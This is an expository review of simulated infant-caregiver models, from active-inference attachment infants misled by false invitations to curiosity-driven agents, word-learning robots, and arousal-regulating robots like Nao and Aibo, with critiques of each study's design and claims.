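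With q at 0.9, the infants kept seeking and used about 1.3 different actions per episode. With q at 0.4, they tried various actions and gradually settled on guarded seeking. With q at 0.1, they soon came to avoid the caregiver, usually after a passing phase of guarded seeking. Cittern and colleagues point out that researchers could look for this phase in real infants.

### False invitations

Next, the caregiver gained a cue, such as a tone of voice or facial expression, that signals how it will behave in the following exchange. The infant takes an inviting cue to mean that it will get attention, and no cue to mean that it will be ignored. An ambiguous cue could mean either. The cue itself neither soothes nor upsets the infant.

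Three probabilities describe the caregiver's honesty. With probability a it gives the inviting cue before attending, with probability b it gives no cue before ignoring, and with probability c it gives the ambiguous cue. The hidden states now include the caregiver's current and next actions, for a total of 12. The infant's reading of the cues is built in, and experience changes only its beliefs about which state follows which. These runs lasted 1,000 episodes.

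| Caregiver | q | a | b | c | What the infant came to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive, honest | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Seek (secure) |
| Unresponsive, honest | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Avoid (avoidant) |
| Inconsistent, honest | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No organised pattern |
| Inconsistent, misleading and ambiguous | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Mostly guarded seeking (ambivalent) |
| Unresponsive, false invitations | 0.05 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | A mixture of guarded seeking and avoiding (disorganised) |

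An inconsistent caregiver produces a more organised infant when its signals are misleading. Accurate signals let the infant seek comfort when attention is coming and stay away when it isn't. An infant that switches like this is probably doing well, but it scores as less organised than one that repeats a single action.

The organising effect was strongest when all cues were ambiguous, when half were accurate and half misleading, and with the mixture in the table. In all three cases, each cue is equally likely before attention and before neglect, so the infant cannot use it to predict which will follow. The infant is then in roughly the same position as with a caregiver who gave no cues, and guarded seeking is again its best choice. The ambivalence may therefore come more from the loss of a useful signal than from deception.

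False invitations from a caregiver who nearly always rejects the infant had the opposite effect. The infant divided its time about equally between guarded seeking and avoiding, often doing both within one episode. Cittern and colleagues define b as the chance of an accurate cue. A b of 0.6 therefore means that false invitations precede 40 percent of the rejections, but they give the figure as 60 percent when describing the result. At 40 percent, the caregiver invites the infant in 43 of every 100 exchanges, and only 5 of those invitations lead to attention.

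The infant keeps returning because it expects to learn something. Guarded seeking with this caregiver lowers its comfort by about 0.82 per exchange. With an honest caregiver, the infant can predict almost everything, so approaching offers at most about 0.4 in information. With this one, if 43 percent of exchanges bring an invitation, learning whether one will come is worth 0.68, and learning whether the caregiver is currently attending is worth another 0.20. The total of 0.88 slightly exceeds the loss of comfort. This is a rough sum, again for a single exchange, and it holds only if the infant treats every cue as a sure sign.

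Cittern and colleagues found the same thing when they separated expected comfort from expected information in their results. Avoidant and disorganised infants expected about equally little comfort from approaching, but expected information stayed much higher for the disorganised infants. The payoffs were identical for both groups, so the difference came from the false invitations alone. Infants whose caregivers rejected them just as often but signalled it accurately settled into avoidance.

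### Whether the mixture is disorganisation

Mary Main and Erik Hesse traditionally explained disorganised attachment as the result of the infant's fear of the caregiver. *Disorganization, Fear and Attachment* sets out a broader version, in which it is enough for the infant to associate the caregiver with alarm, for example because the caregiver is present but unavailable during violence at home. The simulated infant has no fear as such, only a stress level. Cittern and colleagues have therefore shown that false invitations could be enough to produce contradictory behaviour, but not how much of this behaviour in real infants comes from fear.

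Patricia Crittenden, a student of Mary Ainsworth, rejects the idea that these infants lack a strategy. According to Lin (2025), in *Attachment*, she concluded from her work with severely maltreated infants that they combine avoidant and ambivalent strategies to cope with a dangerous parent. The simulation fits her view at least as well as the traditional one. The simulated infant mixes an avoidant act with an ambivalent one, and it chooses each because that act has the highest expected value given its beliefs. Cittern and colleagues describe the underlying drive to reduce uncertainty as optimal.

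Their measure of organisation is also crude. It is based on how consistently the infant chooses one action, so it cannot distinguish a confused infant from one that responds sensibly to honest cues. *Beyond Anxiety and Avoidance* (2026), in a framework for adult romantic attachment, treats high variability alone as insufficient evidence of disorganisation, and the infant with the honest but inconsistent caregiver shows why. The model's three actions also cannot represent the freezing, stifled screams and sudden jerky movements that observers record in real disorganised infants.

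### What was fitted and what is new

Cittern and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the three organised patterns would appear, which makes their appearance weak evidence for the theory. Other kinds of model also produce these patterns. Gagliardi, for instance, simulated avoidant and ambivalent children with a control system, and the trends in need, approach and exploration matched those he expected from the literature.

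The false invitations also came from clinical work. Researchers code disrupted communication between mothers and infants with a scale called AMBIANCE, which includes a category for affective communication errors. Karlen Lyons-Ruth and colleagues had found that certain errors, including inviting the infant to approach and then moving away, were three times as common in mothers of disorganised infants. The simulation provides a possible mechanism for this finding but doesn't independently confirm it.

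The prediction about ambivalent infants is newer. Earlier studies had found that these infants' mothers made more communication errors, but had not linked any particular kind of error to ambivalence. Cittern and colleagues predict that combinations of misleading and ambiguous cues produce ambivalence. A good test would count each kind of cue, record what the mother did next, and measure separately how often she gave effective comfort.

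No such test seems to have appeared. The nearest evidence uses broader scores. *Identifying Risk and Resilience Factors in the Intergenerational Cycle of Maltreatment* reports a correlation of 0.26 between mothers' AMBIANCE scores and their children's disorganised behaviour, or about 7 percent of the variation. It also found no sign that disrupted caregiving explained the link between a mother's own attachment and her child's. Even the score for affective communication errors would be too broad. *Maternal caregiving moderates relations between maternal childhood maltreatment and infant cortisol regulation* defines that category to include inadequate responses to the infant's cues as well as contradictory signals, so a mother can score highly without ever giving a false invitation.

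Santaguida, Pagnoni and Bergamasco (2026) propose in *The fetus/infant* that attachment styles depend on how confident the infant's predictions become, and that a caregiver who sends conflicting emotional messages and is unpredictably available keeps that confidence low. This hypothesis is close to the ambivalent case of Cittern and colleagues, but *The fetus/infant* includes no simulations and leaves out disorganised attachment.

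*Dynamic Representational Synchrony through Collective Predictive Coding* (Tsubamoto and Horii, 2026) simulates a parent that has to learn what the infant's bodily cues mean while the infant learns what feeding, warming or sleep does to its body. Either can propose an action, and the other accepts or rejects it according to its own model. This kept the infant in a better bodily state than letting one of them make all the decisions. The two agents' estimates of the infant's state aligned after about 20 rounds, but their models of the world took about 500 to become accurate. The simulation's cues are always truthful and it does not measure attachment, so it cannot test the effect of misleading cues.

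The weakest assumption in the 2018 model is probably that the infant's reading of cues is fixed. A real baby might learn that a particular parent's warm voice means very little. If the simulated infant could do the same, it could predict little from an invitation that led to attention only 12 percent of the time, and it might give up and avoid the caregiver. Cittern and colleagues leave the learning of cues to future work. They also leave out the return to calm and the exploring that follows it, so their secure infant seeks comfort repeatedly but never uses the caregiver as a base for play.

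### A smile attached to the wrong event

A programmer might make a virtual mother smile whenever the infant comes within two metres, just to make her look friendly, and leave a separate routine to decide whether she comforts it. If that routine rarely runs, she signals comfort that she seldom gives. The simulations suggest that her infant could develop differently from the infant of an equally unresponsive mother with a blank face. This is an inference from one small model, and nobody appears to have tried it with an animated caregiver.

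The learner most at risk is one that values information and already trusts smiles, either because a designer built in that trust or because an earlier caregiver's smiles were reliable. An infant that learned what smiles mean only from this mother might come to ignore them.

A designer can check for the problem by adapting the earlier measure of contingency to the caregiver's own signals:

honesty of a smile = P(comfort follows, given a smile) − P(comfort follows, given no smile)

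For the honest caregivers of Cittern and colleagues, this difference is 1. For the three mixtures of cues that best organised the ambivalent infants, it is 0, since the cues carry no information. For the caregiver who produced disorganised behaviour, it is about 0.12, because she gives attention after 12 percent of her invitations and never without one. The difference should be read alongside how often the caregiver gives comfort at all, since infants settled into a habit of guarded seeking when their caregiver's cues were useless but she comforted them 40 percent of the time.

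## A scripted playmate for a curious infant agent

The caregivers in the attachment models comfort, punish or ignore the infant and do little else. Real parents also feed, talk and play, and a simulated caregiver that does these things needs a body, a room and a much longer script. Researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington began writing such a script for a virtual nursery called SEDRo, short for Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics. *SEDRo* (Pothula, Mondol and colleagues, 2020) describes an infant agent that grows from a fetus into a one-year-old. Its body has 53 motors and 2,110 touch sensors. At first it is near-sighted and too weak to crawl, but its eyes and muscles improve with age. The nursery gives no rewards, but the infant receives a number for the amount of food in its stomach, and the designer of its brain decides how to turn that number into reward.

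The mother in SEDRo acts on a timetable or when the infant does something, such as coo or touch a toy. *Modeling Social Interaction for Baby in Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics* (Mondol, Pothula and Park, 2020) adds that she feeds the infant at set times and whenever it cries from hunger. She also holds up toys and names them, and describes an object when an older infant grabs it. Her movements come from motion-capture recordings of actors. Her speech reaches the infant one letter at a time, so it lacks the exaggerated melody that parents use with babies.

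*A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives an example of what the infant might learn in the nursery. A thirsty infant cries and the mother brings water. After enough repetitions, the infant might say "Wada" instead, and the mother would bring water then too.

The timetable could interfere with this kind of learning because scheduled meals make feeding depend less on crying. If they come often enough, the infant never gets hungry enough to discover that crying brings food.

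Pothula and colleagues concede that nobody could program a mother for every situation, because she would have to react sensibly to whatever the infant babbled. They stop at twelve months partly because conversation before that age runs mostly from mother to baby. For later ages, they suggest that people could play the caregiver in virtual reality or look after a physical robot. Both 2020 papers on the nursery describe work in progress, and neither reports training an infant agent, so they give no evidence of what an infant would learn from a scripted mother.

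### A room with two balls

Chris Doyle and colleagues wrote a far shorter script and did train infants with it, in *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*. Their closed room contains an infant, a caregiver, a pink ball and a green ball. Every tenth of a second, the infant chooses one of 13 actions. It can do nothing, turn left or right, move forward or back, or rotate any of its four arm joints in either direction. It has a 120-degree field of view ahead, but instead of an image, it receives the position, orientation and velocity of everything in view. It also senses where its arms are and whether they have hit anything.

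At the start of each episode, the caregiver waits for the infant to point. To point, the infant must face its target with an arm straight out in front for five timesteps, or half a second. The target determines which game the caregiver plays.

| Infant points at | Game | What the caregiver does | What the infant still controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The caregiver | Hide-and-seek | Walks to a spot behind the infant and waits | She moves to a new spot only after the infant looks her way |
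| The pink ball | Ball rolling | Fetches the ball, rolls it to the infant, waits for a fixed time and fetches it again | She rolls it only after the infant looks her way |
| The green ball | Ball chasing | Fetches the ball and throws it, over and over | Nothing |

A game starts only if the infant points; otherwise, the caregiver watches the infant for the whole episode. Once a game starts, the ball chasing continues whether or not the infant is paying attention, until the episode ends after 2,000 timesteps and the program resets the room.

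### Five versions of curiosity

All the infant's rewards are intrinsic. A neural network called a world model predicts the infant's next observation from its past observations and actions. Doyle and colleagues tested five reward functions. In the formulas, o is what the infant observes, ô is what the world model predicts, and r is the reward.

- Surprise: r = (ô − o)². The infant earns more when its prediction is further off.
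- Uncertainty: r = the variance of ten predictions ô₁, …, ô₁₀, made by ten small networks. The infant earns more when they disagree.
- Novelty: r = (g(o) − f(o))². Here f is a network with fixed random weights, and g learns to copy its output on the observations the infant has had. The copy is poor, and the reward high, when an observation is unfamiliar.
- Learning progress, in two versions: r = (error of an older world model) − (error of the current one). The δ version uses the world model from a fixed number of steps ago, and the γ version uses a running average of past models.

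In the first experiment, Doyle and colleagues trained three infants with each reward for 20 million timesteps, or 10,000 episodes, and compared them with infants that acted at random. The table gives the share of episodes in which the infants started each game. The last column shows how evenly they used the room's floor, where 100 is perfectly even.

| Reward | Hide-and-seek | Ball rolling | Ball chasing | Any game | Use of the room |
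| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (random actions) | 30% | 9% | 0% | 39% | 5 |
| Surprise | 7% | 64% | 2% | 73% | 45 |
| Uncertainty | 38% | 35% | 14% | 87% | 93 |
| Novelty | 15% | 53% | 23% | 91% | 87 |
| Learning progress (δ) | 23% | 14% | 4% | 42% | 40 |
| Learning progress (γ) | 7% | 3% | 4% | 14% | 38 |

The random infants started games by accident. They hardly left their starting place and almost never pointed at the green ball. The uncertainty and novelty infants started games more than twice as often and played all three. The novelty infants kept a fairly stable mix of games throughout training, while the uncertainty infants shifted from one game to another. Infants driven by the γ version of learning progress started games less often than the random infants, so the designer's choice of curiosity matters.

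Doyle and colleagues also tested each infant's world model on the other infants' experience. Models from the uncertainty and novelty infants predicted this experience better than those from the random, surprise and γ infants. The δ infants' models did too, although these infants had started a game in only 42 percent of episodes and had explored much less of the room. In this room, an infant could evidently learn to predict the world well without playing much.

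The researchers conclude that basic social interaction can arise from curiosity alone, without a social reward. The results support this for their room, but the room contains little besides the caregiver to be curious about. Nothing moves unless the infant pushes it or the caregiver moves it. In the two ball games, a machine that launched a ball whenever the infant pointed at it would probably have been just as attractive.

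Curiosity did not have this effect in *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025), where the partner stood out less. Two simulated learning agents move around a circle, and each feels a buzz when it crosses the other agent, a stationary object, or a "shadow" that keeps a fixed distance from the other agent. Both feel it only when they cross each other. The agents developed no preference for each other with a curiosity reward alone, but they did when the researchers rewarded reciprocal behaviour, such as imitating and being imitated. Curiosity may therefore lead an infant to its caregiver only when the caregiver is the most interesting thing around.

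Doyle and colleagues were surprised that the novelty reward succeeded, because it doesn't use a world model. Some human evidence supports the novelty reward. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared children, adults and AI agents in an open-ended computer game. People who progressed further tended to have visited more varied states and gained more control over their surroundings, but progress was not consistently linked to information gain. Variety is closer to the novelty reward than to the uncertainty reward, though the game had no caregiver.

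### An infant that would not stop hitting the ball

The surprise infants mostly chose ball rolling, and spent most of that game hitting the ball back and forth between their arms. Their predictions of the ball stayed poor, so they kept receiving reward.

Suppose a ball the infant has hit is equally likely to end up a metre to the left or a metre to the right. The best prediction is the midpoint, which is wrong by a metre every time, so the squared error stays at 1 however long the infant practises. Ten well-trained networks would all predict this midpoint, so the uncertainty reward would fall to zero, and so would the reward for learning progress. The balls in the simulation follow the laws of physics, but their paths were too hard for this world model to learn. Its error stayed high even for the infants that had collected the data.

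Researchers call this the white noise problem, because an agent with such a reward could watch static on a television indefinitely. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) found that randomness in simple grid worlds changes how well each kind of intrinsic reward works.

The caregiver's script made the problem worse. She fetched the pink ball whenever its time was up and rolled it back to the infant, and she never stopped the game or suggested another one. A human parent would probably have stopped after a few minutes. The same script caused no such fixation in the uncertainty infants, and a surprise infant in an empty room would have had no ball rolled to it. The fixation needed both the surprise drive and the script, so testing either one alone could have missed it. A designer could give the infant a different reward, or have the caregiver change the game after a certain number of rolls.

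### A caregiver who sometimes ignores pointing

The second experiment varied how often the caregiver responded to pointing. At the start of each episode, the program randomly set whether she would respond in that episode. The probability that she would was 1, 5, 20, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and stayed the same throughout an infant's training. All the infants had the uncertainty reward and trained for 10 million timesteps, or 5,000 episodes, so an infant at 1 percent had a responsive caregiver in about 50 episodes and one at 99 percent in about 4,950.

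Doyle and colleagues then collected test cases from infants whose caregivers were either highly responsive (95 or 99 percent) or unresponsive (1 or 5 percent). They split each world model's prediction errors into those about the infant's own body, each ball and the caregiver.

The infant's own body was harder to predict in the cases from infants with unresponsive caregivers, since these infants had spent more of their time trying out their own movements. The balls and the caregiver were harder to predict in the cases from infants with responsive caregivers.

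Both early and late in training, infants with more responsive caregivers predicted the balls and caregiver much better in the lively cases and only slightly worse in the quiet cases. One likely reason is that an infant with a responsive caregiver sees both quiet and lively scenes, because the caregiver stands still at the start of every episode until the infant points, while an infant with an unresponsive caregiver rarely sees a thrown ball. Quiet scenes are also easy to predict. A model that predicts no change will be nearly right about a caregiver who is standing still, which limits how much worse its predictions can get.

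Predictions of the infant's own body showed no such asymmetry. As the caregiver became more responsive, these predictions got worse in the quiet cases by about as much as they improved in the lively ones. The infant apparently practices less with its own arms when it is busy playing.

### Contingency or just more to watch

Doyle and colleagues describe these results as an effect of contingency, but changing the contingency also changed how often the caregiver played. In an episode without responses, she apparently only watches the infant. If infants pointed in 87 percent of episodes, as in the first experiment, a caregiver who responded 99 percent of the time would play in about 86 percent of episodes, and one who responded 1 percent of the time would play in fewer than 1 percent. The infants with responsive caregivers may predict balls better simply because they have seen about a hundred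 times as many games.

The program decides once per episode whether pointing will always work or never work, which also makes the caregiver unlike an inconsistent parent. In the ten-cell world of Zhou and colleagues, an infant beside the inconsistent caregiver had a new chance of comfort at every step, so it was worth waiting. If the program here had instead given the infant a 20 percent chance each time it pointed, ten attempts would have started a game 89 percent of the time. A persistent infant would then have played almost as much as one with a perfectly reliable caregiver.

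A yoked control, like the one Michael Goldstein has used with human babies, would separate the effect of the playmate's responsiveness from the effect of its activity. A second infant would get the same games as the first at the same moments, regardless of its own behavior. If both learned to predict the balls equally well, the benefit came from having more to watch. If the first infant did better, being able to choose the game and the moment helped.

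The caregiver responds to the infant during two of the games, which complicates this. Replaying her exact movements would send the ball to where the first infant had been sitting. Yoking only the start of each game would avoid that, but the second infant could still control when the ball rolled by looking at the caregiver. Running both versions would show whether contingency matters at the start of a game, during it, or both.

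The yoked infants would probably do almost as well at predicting balls, since a ball bounces the same way whoever asked for it. But they couldn't learn that pointing starts a game, and pointing to get a response is arguably the most social thing the infants in this room learn to do.

### Words that bring the right object

A caregiver can lose her contingency without becoming less active, as happens in a model of early word learning. Lemhaouri, Cohen and Cañamero, in *The Role of the Caregiver’s Responsiveness in Affect-Grounded Language Learning*, simulated a humanoid robot called Reachy with three needs: hunger, thirst and curiosity. Each need grows over time until the robot receives an object that satisfies it. The strength of the robot's motivation also depends on what it can see:

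m = d + d × s

Here d is how far the need is from its ideal level, and s is the strength of a visible object that could satisfy it. For example, a robot with a thirst of 0.4 and a hunger of 0.6 would normally ask for food. But if a drink were in full view (s = 1) and no food were visible, its motivation to drink would rise to 0.8 and it would ask for the drink instead.

The robot asks by saying one of ten two-syllable words, which it picks at random at first. The caregiver hands it an object without being able to see what it needs. If the object satisfies the need, the word earns a reward of 1 and the robot raises or lowers its antennae to show satisfaction. Otherwise the word earns −1 and the robot shows frustration. The caregiver uses these reactions to work out what each word means, so the two have to settle on a shared vocabulary. Learning converged after about 75 exchanges. In one example,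 "maba" came to mean hunger, "waba" thirst and "babe" curiosity.

To lower contingency, Lemhaouri and colleagues had the caregiver choose objects at random, ignoring both the word and the robot's reactions. This caregiver still hands over an object after every word. With three objects, one for each need, she is right a third of the time, so every word earns an average of

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3

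No word works better than any other, so the robot can't learn a useful one. The contingent caregiver is no more active, so greater activity can't explain the result, although it could in the room with two balls.

The robot with the random caregiver receives the right object less often. A yoked robot would receive the right object as often as one with a contingent caregiver, regardless of which word it said. Each success would strengthen whatever word it had just used, and it might settle on the same word for hunger and thirst. Its average reward, the measure Lemhaouri and colleagues used, could be high even though a listener couldn't tell from its words what it needed.

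Lemhaouri and colleagues tested contiguity separately, using a caregiver who considers how the robot's needs change over time when she guesses what it wants. She might offer food to a robot that had just had a drink. They found that both properties can make learning faster and more stable. Later accounts, including *Less is More* and *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026), say that contiguity affected the robot's learning, which is easy to misread as a finding about prompt responses. The experiment shows that a caregiver guesses better if she keeps track of time, but it didn't delay her responses, so it doesn't show how long she can wait before answering. Studies of children do link promptness to vocabulary. The review *Why Is Infant Language Learning Facilitated by Parental Responsiveness?* suggests that responses close in time to the infant's act help the infant connect words with the things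 they refer to.

The same setup works with a person as the caregiver. In *A Human-Robot Mutual Learning System with Affect-Grounded Language Acquisition* (2023), the person has to discover the robot's need by offering it objects. According to *Less is More*, the robot learned faster when it reacted differently to the satisfaction of each need, presumably because this made it easier to understand.

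### A caregiver who becomes stricter

Doyle's caregiver required the same half-second of accurate pointing in the last episode as in the first. Parents usually accept a rough attempt from a beginner and expect more later, and a script can do the same.

An early example comes from a robot that learned joint attention, which means looking at the same thing as someone else. Nagai, Asada and Hosoda, in *Developmental Learning Model for Joint Attention*, trained a camera head to turn towards whatever object a caregiver was looking at, using images of her face. A rule decides whether the robot has succeeded:

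reward = 1 if e ≤ θ, and 0 otherwise

θ = E − ε

Here e is the error of the latest attempt, θ is the caregiver's tolerance, E is the robot's average error so far and ε is a small number. The tolerance tightens whenever the average error reaches a new low.

The robot leaves the connections in its neural network unchanged when the reward is 1 and changes them slightly at random when it is 0. The caregiver's tolerance therefore has to start wide and then shrink. A caregiver who was strict from the start would reject almost every early attempt, and the robot would keep altering connections that were roughly right. The robot would stop improving if the caregiver stayed lenient, because rough attempts would still be accepted.

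Robots with the increasingly strict caregiver learned faster than robots whose caregiver was strict throughout. Nagai and colleagues also gave the robot blurred vision that sharpened as it improved. This slowed learning but made the robot more accurate with objects in new positions. A robot with both changes had the lowest final error and succeeded in more than 90 percent of trials with new positions.

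Cohen and Billard (2018), in *Social babbling*, used a similar script for a virtual agent that learned to refer to objects with words and pointing gestures. The caregiver accepted vague pointing at first and became stricter after each success. The agent learned faster this way than with a caregiver who was strict from the start. The same approach might have helped Doyle's infants find the ball-chasing game, which random behaviour almost never started.

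A caregiver's fixed habits can also determine which skills an infant learns. *Reproducing Interaction Contingency Toward Open-Ended Development of Social Actions* (Sumioka, Yoshikawa and Asada, 2010) simulates a robot and a caregiver facing each other across a table with two objects on it. The robot looks for situations where what happens next depends on both what it has just seen and what it does, then learns to repeat them. In one run, it learned to follow the caregiver's gaze by about step 4,500 and to look back at her afterwards by about step 38,000.

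The researchers then varied three of the caregiver's habits: following the robot's gaze, trying to draw its attention to an object, and looking at the robot once both were looking at the same thing. They set the probability of each to 0, 0.5 or 1 and ran every combination ten times. In most cases, the robot learned gaze following first, at about the same point in training. The next skill it learned depended on the caregiver. It generally learned to look back and forth between the caregiver and an object only if she often looked at the robot after they had attended to something together. With some other caregivers, it learned to keep looking at the caregiver once they had made eye contact.

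## People caring for a baby robot

Sumioka and colleagues could set their caregiver's habits to any probability. Nobody can do that with a person, but an experimenter can follow a plan for when to respond, and much of the early work with human caregivers came close to this. Antoine Hiolle, Lola Cañamero and their colleagues spent several years working on a robot that explores, gets overexcited by new things and looks for someone to calm it.

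The most detailed of these studies, *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot* (Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero, 2014), uses a small humanoid robot called Nao, which stands in front of a table of coloured rubber cubes and balls. The robot steps sideways along the table and tries to learn each of seven views. A person can calm it by patting its head or showing it their face.

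### From novelty to a call for help

About three times a second, the robot picks out the largest outlines in its camera image and describes them by size, position and colour. Two neural networks learn these descriptions. One is a memory that tries to recall the whole pattern, and the other sorts patterns into categories. An unfamiliar view produces a large recall error (Err) in the memory and large changes (Sur) in the connections of the sorting network. The average of the two is the stimulation:

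Stim = (Err + Sur) / 2

Comfort depends on C, which is 1 while someone touches the robot's head, and F, which is 1 while the camera detects a face:

Comf(t) = [τ Comf(t−1) + C + F] / (τ + 1) during touch or while a face is visible

Comf(t) = β Comf(t−1) otherwise

A larger τ makes comfort build up more slowly, and a larger β makes it last longer. Stimulation and comfort together determine the robot's arousal:

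Ar(t) = [5 Ar(t−1) + Stim(t)] / 6 if Comf(t) ≤ 0.1

Ar(t) = Ar(t−1) − 0.6 Comf(t) otherwise

Without comfort, arousal moves a sixth of the way towards the current stimulation at each step. If stimulation stayed at 0.8, arousal would rise from zero to above 0.4 in four steps and above 0.6 in eight steps, which take about two and a half seconds. Once comfort exceeds 0.1, stimulation no longer affects arousal, which can only fall, however strange the robot's view is.

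| Arousal | What the robot does |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.4 | Steps sideways to a new view |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Stands still and learns the current view |
| 0.6 or more | Moves its head to look for a face, and gazes at one if it finds it |

If nobody comes, arousal eventually falls as the networks adapt to the view. A caregiver can speed this up and influence what the robot learns. A little comfort brings arousal down to the middle range, so the robot stays and studies what raised its arousal. More comfort lowers arousal below 0.4, and the robot moves on.

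### Needy and independent robots

Hiolle and colleagues gave the robot two profiles that differ only in how it processes comfort. The "needy" profile has τ = 3 and β = 0.7, and the "independent" profile has τ = 8 and β = 0.95.

Suppose someone pats each robot's head for three steps, about a second. If we ignore the brief trace that the sensors keep after a touch, comfort rises to 0.58 in the needy robot and 0.30 in the independent one. The needy robot's comfort then falls below 0.1 within 1.5 seconds, while the independent robot's takes 6.6 seconds. For several seconds after the pat, nothing the independent robot sees can arouse it.

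In the first two experiments, the caregiver was a scripted program, and no person took part. The program answered every call by changing the robot's face and touch readings one second later, a delay the researchers had found to be typical of a person standing nearby.

In the first experiment, the table held only a few objects. Each profile had ten runs, of which the paper presents one representative run. Both robots reached the far end of the table after about 50 seconds and were back at about 83 seconds, but the needy robot asked for comfort much more often on the way.

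The second experiment used a more crowded table and another ten runs per profile. The needy robot called more often than it had at the simpler table and spent longer at medium arousal, while the independent robot called no more often than before. The needy robot took 170 seconds to go through the setup twice, and the independent robot took 140.

Hiolle and colleagues conclude that the independent robot explored more and the needy robot learned more. The walking times support the claim about exploration. The claim about learning is an inference from the time the needy robot spent standing in front of objects at medium arousal, since the paper gives no score for what either robot had learned. Showing both robots the seven views again afterwards and comparing their recall errors would have tested the claim about learning directly.

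### A robot that adjusts to being ignored

For the third experiment, the researchers let the robot estimate how responsive its caregiver was. The estimate, Resp, starts at 0.5 and changes at every step the robot spends looking for a person:

Resp ← Resp + 0.03 (1 − Resp) if Comf > 0.1

Resp ← Resp − 0.03 (1 − Resp) otherwise

The robot then uses it to set the two comfort parameters:

β = 0.7 + 0.3 (1 − Resp)

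τ = 3 + 7 (1 − Resp)

When Resp is close to 1, the robot has the needy profile. At some lower value, it has something like the independent profile. Near 0, its comfort would hardly fade at all.

This time the experimenter was the caregiver, and alternated between answering the robot's calls and ignoring them. In the one run of five that the paper describes, the experimenter answered every call for the first 150 seconds, and the robot became needier. The experimenter then ignored calls at about 170 and 240 seconds, and the robot's settings moved towards independence. When the experimenter comforted it again at about 320 seconds, the effect of the comfort lasted longer and the robot went exploring.

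The equations make the robot slow to detect that good care has stopped. The gap between Resp and 1 shrinks by 3 percent with each comforted step of searching and grows by 3 percent with each fruitless one. After 100 comforted steps the gap is only 0.024, and it takes about 100 fruitless steps, or half a minute of searching, to return to 0.5. The robot recovers from neglect faster, since an estimate that had fallen to 0 would need only 23 comforted steps to reach 0.5.

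Unlike the infants in Petters's model, the robot calls more when people answer it promptly. Prompt answers widened those infants' safe-range, so they called less. The designers chose the direction of the effect in both cases, so neither model is evidence about whether answering a baby's cries promptly makes it cry more or less. Hiolle and colleagues chose theirs because they wanted a robot that would stop bothering people who preferred to be left alone.

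The third experiment shows that the adaptation works with real touch and human timing. It provides little evidence about natural care, because the experimenter timed the responses to test the robot. A person following such a plan acts much like a scripted caregiver. An untrained caregiver might get bored, comfort the robot before it called, or pick up a toy and start a game.

### Whether one style of care is best

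Drawing on attachment research, Hiolle and colleagues start from the principle that no caregiving style is best for every infant. They argue that, of their two robots, the needy one required a constantly present caregiver and the independent one a more hands-off caregiver.

In the first two experiments, however, both robots had the same caregiver, which answered every call after one second. It was busier with the needy robot only because that robot called more. To show that the robots needed different styles of care, the researchers would have had to pair each robot with each kind of caregiver and find that the two robots did better with different caregivers.

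An earlier study did compare two caregiving styles, though with only one profile. In *Eliciting Caregiving Behavior in Dyadic Human-Robot Attachment-Like Interactions*, Hiolle, Cañamero and colleagues (2012) put Aibo, Sony's robot dog, on a children's play mat with toys. In ten runs, the experimenter answered the robot's every call. In another ten, the experimenter stroked it a few times at the start and then left it alone. Each run lasted ten minutes.

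| Average over the run (lower is better) | Attentive caregiver | Mostly absent caregiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall error | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Changes in the sorting network | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Attentive care was better on both measures, partly because it ended a search that the designers had built in. Without comfort, the robot keeps moving its head to look for a face, which fills its networks with views of the room instead of the mat. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that a faster learning algorithm would not have produced the same result.

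*Why should you care?* (Hiolle and Cañamero, 2008), the first study in the series, also varied the caregiver's behaviour. In 2014, Hiolle and colleagues wrote of this study that neither constant attention nor no attention was ideal, because in every run the robot eventually learned everything around it and kept turning in a "bored state". But a moderately attentive caregiver would presumably also have run out of new things to show the robot.

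The principle may still be right, since a robot that must find its way around a house quickly has different needs from one that must recognise every object on a shelf. The 2014 paper makes a similar point about its two profiles. But this argument is based on what the robot is for, and the experiments show only that the same caregiving rule can lead to different amounts of care and different exploration. When the researchers compared two styles, the more attentive one did better.

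### When the parent's face goes still

A person also played the parent in a simulation of the still-face experiment. In the original experiment with babies, a parent plays normally, then stops and holds a blank expression, then starts playing again. Babies typically smile less during the blank period and try to get the parent to play again.

Ogino, Nishikawa and Asada (2013), in *A motivation model for interaction between parent and child*, built a virtual infant that watches a person through a webcam. It represents its own emotional state and the person's by two numbers, arousal and pleasure. A variable called relatedness grows when the two states match:

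relatedness(t) = (1 − μ) relatedness(t−1) + ν × similarity(t)

stress(t) = relatedness(t) × e^(−5 × similarity(t))

The constants μ and ν set how fast relatedness fades and grows. When the person's face is blank, similarity is 0 and stress equals relatedness, so a blank face causes more stress the closer the pair were beforehand. At a similarity of 0.5, stress would be only 8 percent of relatedness.

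The experimenter smiled, looked surprised and waved a red object for two minutes, kept still with a blank face for two minutes, and then resumed playing. Relatedness reached its maximum of 1 after 118 seconds and fell to 0.33 around the end of the blank period. The infant's pleasure dropped during this period, its arousal rose sharply, and it became much more likely to wave its arms for attention. Its pleasure recovered when play resumed.

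The result resembles what babies do, but Ogino and colleagues compared the two only qualitatively, and their infant does not look away from the parent as real babies do. The drop also follows fairly directly from the equations. It also occurred with a simulated parent, so it did not depend on a human one.

When the simulated parent repeated the same movement throughout, relatedness never rose above about 0.1. The movement stopped being novel, so the parent and infant had little excitement to share. A parent with random movements and expressions did no better, because its emotions rarely matched the infant's.

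### Caregivers who could decide for themselves

In the second half of the 2012 study, Hiolle and colleagues gave people more freedom by letting them decide when to calm the robot. At the Science Museum in London, 21 adult visitors each spent three minutes with a needy version of Aibo and three with an independent one. Half met the needy version first. The researchers explained what the barking and flashing lights meant and how to calm the robot. Visitors then rated each version from 1 to 5.

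| | Needy | Independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoyment | 3.85 | 2.71 |
| Reactivity of the robot | 3.43 | 2.16 |
| Willingness to assist | 3.56 | 3.00 |
| Autonomy of the robot | 2.67 | 3.55 |
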